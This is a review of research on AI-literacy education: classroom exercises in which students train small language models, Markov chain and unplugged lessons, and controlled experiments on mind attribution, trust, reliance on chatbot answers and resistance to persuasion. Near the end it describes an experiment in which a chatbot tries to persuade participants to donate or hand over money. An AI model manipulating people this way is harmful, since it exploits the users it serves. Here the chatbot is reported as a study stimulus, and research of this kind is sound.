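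Researchers could also ask people to rephrase the remark. A programmer who says "it thinks the file is missing" can say "it was given the wrong folder" instead without losing any meaning. Someone who can't rephrase "it was sorry" without using another word for a feeling probably means it as more than shorthand, or has no mechanical explanation to offer. A time limit would help to separate both cases from habit. If people agree that "ChatGPT wants to help" more often when they have to answer quickly, as Shtulman and Valcarcel's work suggests they might, then they think of the human explanation first and correct it on reflection. The time limit should have little effect on people who are only using shorthand.

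Results for one mental-state word, such as "know", shouldn't be generalized to others. Colombatto's participants credited ChatGPT with knowing things far more than with feeling guilty, and the same person could mean "it remembers me" literally and "it was sorry" figuratively.

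## Did students who trained a small model change their explanations?

A belief about what a chatbot does should be easier to correct than a habit of treating it as a person. Someone who thinks a language model searches the web can train one on a laptop and watch it write without searching. Pope and Tedre tried roughly this with first-year Finnish students on a compulsory computing course, the same students who had blamed translation from English.

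The exercise took a week, and the course had not yet covered machine learning. Students first answered two short questions about how and why language models go wrong. For homework they trained small models and wrote brief reflections on how and why the output had changed. Then they answered the same two questions again. Pope and Tedre compared the answers of 162 students who completed every part and agreed to take part in the research.

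### Training a model in a web browser

The students used the Little Language Machine, a web page on which anyone can train a very small transformer, the attention-based type of network that large language models also use. They worked through these steps:

1. Choose a text. The page offers collections such as children's stories and Shakespeare, and students can also upload their own. An indicator shows whether there is enough text for the chosen model.
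2. Choose a model, either untrained or already partly trained.
3. Start the training. The browser adjusts the weights and displays the average penalty for wrong predictions as it changes.
4. Generate some text, at any stage, and compare it with earlier attempts.

Everything runs on the student's device, and no data goes to a server. One model has 4 million weights and a context of 128 tokens. A smaller one has 2 million weights, needs about a quarter of a gigabyte of memory and treats each character as a token. According to Generation AI's *GenAI NanoGPT*, the documentation for the underlying software, such models can train even on phones and tablets.

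An untrained character model gives every character nearly the same probability, so its output is noise. With 200 characters, each gets about 0.5 percent, and the penalty for each prediction is about 5.3. Training can lower the penalty quickly by making spaces and common letters more probable. The model then improves by learning which letters tend to follow each other, and later which short words do. When the average penalty has fallen to 1.5, for example, the model typically gives the right character a probability of about 22 percent, and much of the output consists of real words. Pope and Tedre report that coherent text usually appears within minutes. The text still tends to wander off topic because the model has access to only the previous 128 characters, or about 25 words.

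### What the students wrote

Pope and Tedre sorted the students' explanations by what they blamed for strange output. They mention eight categories and list seven:

| Category | What the student blamed |
|---|---|
| Training data | Too little text, poor text or biased text |
| Model deficiencies | The way the model works, such as predicting and choosing at random |
| Bad prompt | The user's request |
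| Bad search query | A failure to find information on the web |
| Translation issues | A failure to translate English results into Finnish |
| Lack of intelligence | The absence of human-like intelligence |
| Hallucinations | Hallucination itself |

(The last of these only gives the problem another name.)

Combined mentions of search and translation fell from 37 before the exercise to 10 afterwards. Mentions of training data rose from 20 to 62, or from about 12 to 38 percent of the students. Pope and Tedre also conclude that students moved away from anthropomorphic explanations, but that conclusion is harder to judge because the text of their paper gives no figures for "lack of intelligence".

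A few of the 37 mentions may have been correct. The questions were about language models, but a student thinking of ChatGPT could rightly blame a poor web search for some wrong answers.

### Could the change be chance?

Pope and Tedre tested the rise in training-data explanations with a two-proportion z-test and report a z of 5.09. Their counts give about 5.4, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The test assumes that different people answered before and after, but the same 162 people answered both times, so a paired test is more appropriate.

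The usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the students who changed their answer. If the exercise had no effect, the number who took up the training-data explanation (*b*) should roughly equal the number who dropped it (*c*). The test statistic is *z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

The paper doesn't give *b* and *c*, but its totals limit them. Since mentions of training data rose by 42, *b* must be 42 more than *c*. At one extreme, all 20 students who mentioned training data at the start mentioned it again, along with 42 others. At the other, none of those 20 mentioned it again, and 62 other students did. The same reasoning applies to the fall in search and translation.

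| Change | Fewest possible switches | z | Most possible switches | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, 20 to 62 | 42 took it up, none dropped it | 6.5 | 62 took it up, 20 dropped it | 4.6 |
| Search or translation, 37 to 10 | 27 dropped it, none took it up | 5.2 | 37 dropped it, 10 took it up | 3.9 |

Even a z of 3.9 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the choice of test doesn't matter much.

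The calculation assumes that each mention came from a different student. If nearly every student who mentioned search at the start also mentioned translation, the 37 mentions could have come from as few as 19 students, and z could then be as low as 1.7, which is well within the range of chance. This is unlikely, because Pope and Tedre drew a diagram of students moving from one category to another, which suggests that they gave each student a single category.

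### Why the answers changed

It is less certain that training a model caused the change. Every student did the exercise, so there was no control group. The first test also gave students a reason to look the question up, discuss it or ask ChatGPT, and they had a week to do so. Pope and Tedre could rule out the course's own teaching because it had not yet covered the subject.

The study may have had a rough comparison group. The final test had 222 participants, but only 198 students had completed both the first test and the training, so at least 24 people took the final test after missing one or both. If enough of them had skipped the training, their answers would show roughly what students wrote without it. The paper doesn't report those answers, and students who skip homework probably differ from those who do it.

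The exercise also made training data an obvious answer when someone asked students afterward why models produce strange text. They had spent their time choosing texts and watching a model improve as it trained, and they had just written about why its output changed. A week of homework on writing prompts might have led more of them to blame the prompt.

For the same reason, a student who stopped mentioning web search may not have stopped believing in it. Students answer an open question with whatever explanation comes to mind first, and research on learning science has found that old ideas often survive alongside new ones. A more direct test would be to ask students whether a model can answer a question without internet access.

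Some of the 62 training-data explanations may also be wrong. Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. That is a good explanation for the errors of a model trained for a few minutes on children's stories, but not for those of ChatGPT, which was trained on far more text than anyone could read. ChatGPT does make some errors because the relevant facts are rare in its training text, so the students were partly right, but the random draw and fine-tuning also contribute. Someone who learned only that more training improves output might expect a large enough model to stop making things up.

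A student who says "the data set is too small" might still believe that the model searches its training text for an answer and fails to find one.

### Teenagers who still thought the model searched

Some American teenagers held that belief after building their own models. Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Building to Understand*, describe a week-long workshop at a science centre for sixteen 14- and 15-year-olds. Small groups collected recipes, film scripts or song lyrics, and the researchers trained models on these overnight. The data sets had only about 22,000 to 230,000 tokens, so the models' output was rough. One recipe, from a model trained on food in children's television programmes, listed "1 cup milk" three times in a row.

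The teenagers received much more teaching than the Finnish students. They acted out the parts of an artificial neuron, compared models after different amounts of training, and saw how temperature changed the output. By the last day, one could explain that a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds another number. Another, who chose the pseudonym Meow Meow, said that the output depended on "some probability of word tokens".

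Meow Meow also said that models "search data and then it gives you the output". A boy called Darwin in the paper said that the AI first searches, then thinks, and then finds the most efficient answer. Others believed that a model gives the average answer, or that it condenses the data set.

The researchers set out to list the teenagers' ideas rather than count them, so the study can't show how many of the sixteen thought that models search. It also has no comparison group. On the first and last days, the teenagers arranged cards to show how they thought AI works, but the analysis covers only the last three days and doesn't compare the two sets of cards. The study does show that a person can use the right vocabulary about tokens and probability and still believe that models search.

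Morales-Navarro and colleagues see such ideas as material for learners to refine rather than errors to remove. For instance, "It condenses the data" is fairly close to the truth about the weights. The idea that the model searches is a worse starting point, because it leads people to expect a real source behind every statement.

Exercises of this kind may even encourage students to think that a model consults its training data each time it writes, because students who spend days cleaning a data set see the data go in and the text come out. A teacher could address this in a few minutes with the Little Language Machine, which lets students save a trained model and load it again later. Students could load a model without its training text, predict whether it will still write, and try it.

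### Simpler models in school classes

Some teachers use models simple enough for pupils to see every step. *A Markov Chain Tool for Grade 6-12 Learners to Explore Generative AI* (Ellis, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes one for English lessons. A Markov chain chooses each word based only on the word before it. The tool draws a bubble for every word in a text, with arrows from it to the words that follow it.

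Their example is the sentence "My name is Jimmy and my cat's name is Alfredo." The word "my" is followed once by "name" and once by "cat's", so each has a probability of one half. The same goes for "Jimmy" and "Alfredo" after "is". Every other word has only one possible successor. If a pupil starts the chain at "my", it has a 1 in 4 chance of writing "my name is Alfredo" and stopping. That is false, although the only sentence the model learned from was true. The chance of getting the original sentence back is 1 in 16.

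Training a small model is a good way to show pupils how a program can invent something without searching, lying or malfunctioning. It also shows them how limited such a simple model is. When they used a list of ways to say thank you, they could get phrases like "Thank you are the best", because a model that looks back only one word can't tell the different uses of "you" apart.

Just over 140 American pupils, mostly aged 14 to 18, used the tool. Ellis and colleagues report that the pupils got better at reading and explaining Markov chains, and that they talked about generative AI as next-word prediction. The paper gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. Answers to questions about Markov chains also can't show whether pupils changed their minds about ChatGPT.

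In a related pilot in spring 2025, a Californian school taught 20 pupils, mostly aged 16 or 17, a set of lessons that included the Markov chain tool. *AI Education Across the Curriculum*, by Chao, Ellis and colleagues, reports that the average score on four general questions about AI rose from 2.385 to 3.154 out of 4. The p-value was 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. With 20 pupils or fewer, those two averages are possible only if 13 were counted, so several seem to have missed a test. A flooded classroom and unexpected field trips also cut the teaching time. The gain may be real, but the evidence for it is weak, and the four questions were not about how chatbots write.

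*LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) uses no computer. Participants count which words follow which in a children's book, enter the counts in a paper grid, and then roll dice to choose each next word. About 400 people have taken part, most of them senior Australian public servants. Swift says the project has not yet tested what participants learn or compared them with anyone else.

Participants most often report learning that language models are "just" doing probability and randomness, without reasoning or understanding. Swift counts this as a success, and it is better than believing that a model looks up its answers in a database. But the participants learned it from a grid of word pairs, which can't show what a much larger network does. The grid has no way to select a rhyme before generating the line that leads up to it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Some people may therefore replace the database idea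 with the idea that a chatbot is merely autocomplete.

Swift's optional lessons partly correct this. In one, participants vote on the sentences their model produced, then add one to the count for each word pair they liked and subtract one for each they didn't. This is a paper version of learning from human preferences. In another, a trigger word pauses the writing while a person acting as a tool supplies a result. The tool lesson could teach people when a chatbot actually looks something up, but most workshops cover only the basic lessons.

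### A comparison group, but no later test

The classroom study with the best comparison group involved younger children and a different kind of model. In *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed*, Erbaş and Topçubaşı (2026) worked with 93 third-grade pupils in four classes at a Turkish primary school. For eight weeks, two classes built Lego devices and trained programs to recognise body poses, while the other two had their ordinary lessons.

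The pupils built some devices that learned from examples and others that followed fixed rules, such as a light that comes on when a sensor detects movement. They had to explain the difference each time. In a recycling task, they trained a program to recognise poses that they had labelled as paper, plastic or glass, and had to work out that it recognised only the poses, not the rubbish itself. When a program failed, they checked whether the fault was in the code or the examples, and retrained it with more varied examples.

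These children were learning to tell written rules from learned ones, a distinction that many adults in the Searchlight poll missed.

The classes that built the devices did far better on the final test of AI knowledge. After allowing for starting scores, whether a pupil had taken the special lessons accounted for 63 percent of the remaining variation. Both groups took the test twice, so practice can't explain the gap. But the test covered material that only one group had studied, for eight weeks. The corresponding figure for computational thinking, a broader skill that includes breaking problems into steps and finding errors, was only 20 percent. Each group had just two classes, so differences in teachers or pupils may also have contributed.

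The study shows that young children can learn how a trained system differs from a programmed one, but not whether building things teaches this better than a clear explanation of the same length, or whether pupils would apply the distinction to a chatbot. Researchers have also used comparison groups to test lessons on language models. In one such lesson, from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a model in training.

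None of these classroom studies reports a test weeks or months after the teaching ended. Such tests also seem to be rare in neighbouring fields; *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* notes that few studies of AI ethics teaching include one. A delayed test of the Finnish students would need careful timing, because once their course reached machine learning, the lectures could also improve their answers. Researchers could then separate the effect of the lectures from that of training a model only by including a group that had attended the lectures without training one.

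## What do controlled experiments with short lessons show?

Pope and Tedre couldn't tell how much of their students' change came from training a small model, because every student trained one. Researchers can solve this problem by randomly assigning people to a lesson, a different lesson or no lesson. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the lesson.

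In most controlled experiments with short lessons on language models, researchers recruit adults online and teach them for between a few minutes and most of an hour. Some researchers test what people know about how a model works, while others measure how much of a mind people think it has, how much they trust it, or whether they follow its advice.

### Machine, tool or companion

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Allison Chen and colleagues randomly divided 470 American adults into four groups in November 2024. None had specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes and the fourth watched nothing.

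The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, an ending and a passage on how models learn from text. They differed in the middle:

- The machine video explained next-word prediction. Its example was "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", after which a model might select "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The narrator also covered the word-by-word loop and the random draw.
- The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing prompts.
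- The companion video presented language models as social partners, and showed the model as a robot where the other two showed a box.

Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7.

| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
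| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the average rating by about a third of a point. The increase remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it told them. The machine and tool videos did not clearly change the ratings.

The machine video may still have worked as a lesson. The physiological and emotional ratings were already so low that the video could hardly have reduced them. The cognitive ratings had more room to fall, but they included "doing computations", and someone who has just learned that a model calculates probabilities has good reason to rate that item highly.

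The script also explained the mechanism by comparing it with human thinking. The narrator asked viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer, suggested that they had "paid attention" to words such as "favorite", and told them that attention in language models works similarly. A viewer could learn the mechanism and still think that a model reads much as they do. The result also fits the idea that people keep using the intentional stance because it predicts replies well, since the video didn't offer a better way to predict them.

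The machine video made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 out of 7, against 4.70 in the no-video group) and more positive about language models (4.98 against 4.48). Each of the three videos also made people surer of their ratings of language models' mental capacities, including the companion video, which had raised those ratings.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video raised the ratings again.

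### Which lesson teaches the mechanism best?

Other researchers use tests with right and wrong answers, because ratings like these don't show whether someone knows how a model writes. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a web page of the same name that runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in the browser. Users can type their own text, follow it through a diagram of the network, and change the temperature to see the probabilities shift.

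Ninety adults took part, in three groups of 30. All were interested in generative AI but knew little about it. One group used Transformer Explainer, another read a well-known blog post, and the third watched a popular video series from 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel on YouTube. Participants had up to 45 minutes and then took a seven-question quiz without notes.

The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly. The blog and video groups both did worse, with a p-value of 0.021 for each comparison, although the paper plots their averages in a chart without stating them. (The tests were one-sided, so they looked only for an advantage for the new tool. Doubling the p-values to allow for a difference in either direction gives 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.)

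Most of the quiz was about the parts of the network, such as why a layer has several parallel attention components. One question was about how a transformer generates text, but Transformer Explainer users had no significant advantage on it. They did significantly better than the video group on the overall architecture, and better than the blog group on what temperature and similar settings do. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a hands-on tool teaches more about the inside of a network than a video does, and weaker evidence that such a tool corrects the idea that chatbots look things up.

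Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of their 128 participants, for reasons such as failing easy questions about the material or spending too little time on it. This removes people who weren't trying, but it weakens the random assignment, because the people excluded after a dull lesson may differ from those excluded after a lively one.

In November 2026 Lincroft and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, PatchLens. PatchLens applies the logit lens to every layer of a large open model and shows the results as a grid of words. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's to carry out the swap that makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris.

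Sixty-one adults without formal training in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer and then took a 13-question test. The 32 PatchLens users averaged 7.44 and the 29 Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so Transformer Explainer may teach clearly better, or the two may teach about equally well.

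The study was too small to be conclusive. With 61 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. Detecting a difference of 1.22 would have taken roughly 200 people, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. The study also had no pretest, to save time and avoid drawing attention to the material, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned. The Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in learning about AI, which may account for some of its lead.

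### Producing an answer or retrieving it

In one question, Lincroft and colleagues directly address the belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database. They describe a chatbot that "cannot search the web or use other lookup tools" and that gives a correct answer, then ask what the model did.

| Option, in brief | Marked as |
|---|---|
| It looked up the answer in an internal database of facts | Wrong |
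| It found the closest stored question and returned the answer saved with it | Wrong |
| It wrote a new answer based on patterns learned in training, and this happened to be true | Correct |
| It applied facts and rules it had memorised in training | Wrong |

This is a better question than Searchlight's in one respect, because it rules out live search.

This topic was also one of three that together accounted for nearly two-thirds of Transformer Explainer users' lead over PatchLens users. PatchLens users did better on it than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but it was among their weakest topics. A grid full of readable words may make a network look like a place where words are stored, but with one question and about 30 people in each group, the result could equally be due to chance. PatchLens users were slightly ahead on two related topics, that a model predicts the next token and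 that false output comes from the normal process rather than a fault.

Someone who answered this question wrong by choosing the last option might still understand language models quite well, because that option fairly describes what Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it combined two facts to get from Dallas to Austin. To estimate how many people still think that models look up answers in a database, researchers would have to count only the first two options.

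The test also asks how a chatbot's memory feature works, and PatchLens users could try a related example. One tutorial prompt refers to an earlier message about the user's favourite colour without naming the colour, then ends with "My favorite color is". The model can only guess, because it never received any earlier message. Three participants wrote their own versions, including "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users, although that tool also accepts any text.

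### A lesson on one thing and a test on another

Neither of these studies had a group without a lesson. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) included one in *Thinking Like a Scientist*. They assigned 605 adults in the United States to one of four topics, and to an interactive web page, a PDF with the same explanations, or no lesson. About 150 of them were assigned the topic of language models. Its interactive page let people hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model would put in the gap, and edit the rest of the sentence to see how the predictions changed.

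Scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups, to 66 percent after the web page, 68 percent after the PDF and 63 percent with no lesson. Across all four topics, the format of the lesson made no significant difference to final scores once Zhao and colleagues adjusted for starting scores.

They suggest that language models may be harder to learn about than topics such as fairness, because they work by probability and are less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suspect that the problem is how lessons display a model. A simpler explanation is that people answered different questions before and after the lesson. The first pair of questions on language models was about a tool for summarising scientific papers, and the second, which may have been harder, was about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a brief. On the fairness topic, the scores of people who had no lesson rose from 39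 to 75 percent, which shows how much changing the questions can affect scores.

The questions described a situation and asked what could go wrong and what to do about it. They didn't ask how models generate text either. One correct answer about the lawyer was that the model might give incorrect or outdated information about earlier cases. Steven Schwartz could have chosen that answer after his hearing while still believing that ChatGPT was a flawed search engine. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a lesson changes how people think models generate text.

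### Feeling that one understands

People who used Zhao and colleagues' interactive page on language models rated their own knowledge of AI higher afterwards, at 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.56 before, even though their test scores fell. Self-ratings rose by 0.15 among people given the PDF. They rose by 0.08 among people who had no lesson, which was not statistically significant.

Cho and colleagues found a similar mismatch. People who watched videos rated their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer users did, but scored lower on the quiz. One viewer said the video "was not confusing, but hard to retain". Cho and colleagues attribute this to an illusory sense of understanding, citing Rozenblit and Keil's work on zips and locks. People can mistake the ease of following a smooth explanation for knowledge.

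In the PatchLens study, the two groups rated their ability to explain the material almost equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens users and 3.30 for the others. But PatchLens users had answered 57 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for the others. Self-ratings were therefore a poor way to compare the two lessons, although within each group people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher.

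A lesson can also make people less sure of themselves. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used the logit lens on an open model through a programming notebook. One student gave the model the pairs "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this.

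Most of the students felt they understood more about how models generate text. Some became more confident in explaining it and others less, and those who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start. One with a background in computer science wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret the loss of confidence as a more accurate view of the students' own knowledge, because the same students were making competent observations. That's plausible, but the workshop had no test that could check it. It is also hard to know how closely a few philosophy students who chose to attend a summer school on AI resemble other people.

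### Following a chatbot's answers

Chen and colleagues' second experiment tested whether a lesson makes people use chatbots more carefully. Participants received eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, along with replies from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones also contradicted themselves. One reply stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that scuba diving there "has been completely banned".

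Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, and the video they had watched did not significantly affect this rate. They agreed with 85 percent of the consistent replies and 62 percent of the contradictory ones. Viewers of the machine video agreed with only 57 percent of the contradictory replies, compared with about 64 percent for the other three groups combined.

The explanation of next-word prediction may therefore have made people quicker to notice or act on a contradiction, even though the script never mentioned that models can write false statements. Perhaps people who think of a program choosing words one at a time are less inclined to assume that a contradiction must make sense. But this didn't necessarily make them more accurate, since Theta's contradictory replies were right as often as they were wrong. None of the videos helped people with wrong answers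 that were consistent. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory, and participants agreed with Theta somewhat more often when it was wrong (80 percent) than when it was right (71 percent), though the difference could be due to chance.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned pupils in their last year of high school to a control group or to a text explaining how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved mathematical puzzles, whose answers they could check, with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were incorrect. They adopted the incorrect recommendations 52.1 percent of the time. The text didn't reduce this rate, but it made pupils ignore correct recommendations more often.

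A lesson can make people more or less willing to accept answers in general, or it can make them better at telling good answers from bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils accept 80 percent of correct recommendations and 52 percent of incorrect ones. A useful lesson would lower the second figure without lowering the first. Puppart and Aru's text seems to have lowered acceptance of correct recommendations without lowering acceptance of incorrect ones. Knowing that ChatGPT predicts text gives a pupil a general reason for doubt, but the pupil still has to work through a puzzle to find out which answer is wrong.

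Teaching people what to do may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop on students who used a language model for a science task. According to Lincroft and colleagues, the workshop improved how students reworded their questions and how accurately they judged the model's replies.

Lincroft and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vu, Cummings and Park on "inoculation" training, which warns people in advance about an influence so they can resist it. The training led students to verify ChatGPT's output more.

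### Warnings, trust and persuasion

Some researchers have tried to change when people turn to a chatbot. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues) tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems. For riskier problems, the average rating was about 2.4 out of 5 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. For less risky problems, the lessons made no difference.

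This is the selective change that Puppart and Aru's pupils didn't show. Ayre and colleagues' task was easier in one way, because people can often tell that a question is risky before they ask it but have to read an answer to tell that it is wrong. People who saw the animation or images also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less. However, the study measured intentions, and people may not act on them when they are worried.

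Lowering people's trust in chatbots doesn't necessarily help them decide when to use one. In an experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of using language models for health questions reduced general trust in the models by 0.45 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. Overall, participants became no more confident about when to rely on a model. Those who did better on a test of AI knowledge did become more confident in their decisions, while those who did worse mostly just lost trust. A warning may be more useful to people who already know enough to interpret it, but people who know more about AI probably differ from others in other ways too.

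Qihui Fan and colleagues tested whether learning how a model works makes people harder to persuade. For *Train Yourself as an LLM*, they built an exercise in which people take the role of a language model in training. Players first choose likely next tokens, then imitate sample answers, then pick the better of two replies. Each bad choice raises a penalty. In December 2025, 141 American adults did the exercise and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

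People who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 compared with 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70. They were also less likely to consider finding information an appropriate use of AI (44 percent compared with 51, among those who answered an optional question). Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Fan and colleagues point out that both lessons discussed AI's limitations, which may explain the fall. Chen and colleagues' machine video didn't discuss errors, which may be why its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who had watched nothing.

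Each participant then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to Save the Children, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel. The exercise cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37 percent of those who did the exercise would have been. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval ranging from a 1 percent reduction to a 66 percent reduction.

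Even if the effect is real, it may not come from understanding how models work, because the exercise also taught people about persuasion. It included manipulative messages as examples, had people produce persuasive text about losing weight, and showed how language models use emotional appeals. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a warning alone may be enough. Its experiments compared people who read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views with people who read no warning. To isolate the effect of learning how models work, researchers would need to compare Fan and colleagues' exercise with a version that leaves out the material on persuasion.

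Less persuasion may also not always be better. After the exercise, fewer people gave to Save the Children and fewer handed over money for no reason, though the study was too small to conclude much about either result separately.

### What changed and for how long

Sorted by what the researchers measured, the results look like this:

| Outcome | Changed | No clear change |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers | Higher with Transformer Explainer than with a blog post or video | PatchLens against Transformer Explainer; web page, PDF or no lesson in Zhao and colleagues' study |
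| Attributed minds | Higher after the companion video | Machine and tool videos |
| Confidence | Higher after the machine and tool videos, and after Zhao and colleagues' web page and PDF | Information about health risks, on average |
| Trust | Lower after Ayre and colleagues' health lessons and after information about health risks | Fan and colleagues' exercise against a history video |
| Behaviour | Less agreement with contradictory replies after the machine video; less persuasion after Fan and colleagues' exercise; better questioning after Clerc and colleagues' workshop | Acceptance of wrong answers after Puppart and Aru's text |

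The lessons mostly changed what they directly addressed. A lesson on risky health questions made people warier of asking them, and a workshop on questioning a chatbot improved students' questions. Explaining how chatbots generate text improved people's answers about that process. There is little evidence that such explanations also change behaviour, and most of it comes from the machine video's effect on contradictory replies. People who understand that a chatbot predicts text may still need separate practice in checking what it writes.

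These experiments also don't show how much a lesson reduces the belief that language models look up their answers in a database. Lincroft and colleagues asked a good question about this belief, but everyone who answered had just had a lesson. Chen and colleagues included a group that watched no video, but they compared ratings of mental capacities and attitudes rather than beliefs about how models generate text. Zhao and colleagues had an untaught group but didn't ask about the mechanism.

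It is also unclear how long any of the effects last. The Chen, Zhao, Cho and Lincroft teams all tested people in the same session as the lesson, and all four papers mention this as a limitation. Lincroft and colleagues think people may forget the mechanism especially easily, because they go back to a chat window that shows none of what they learned.
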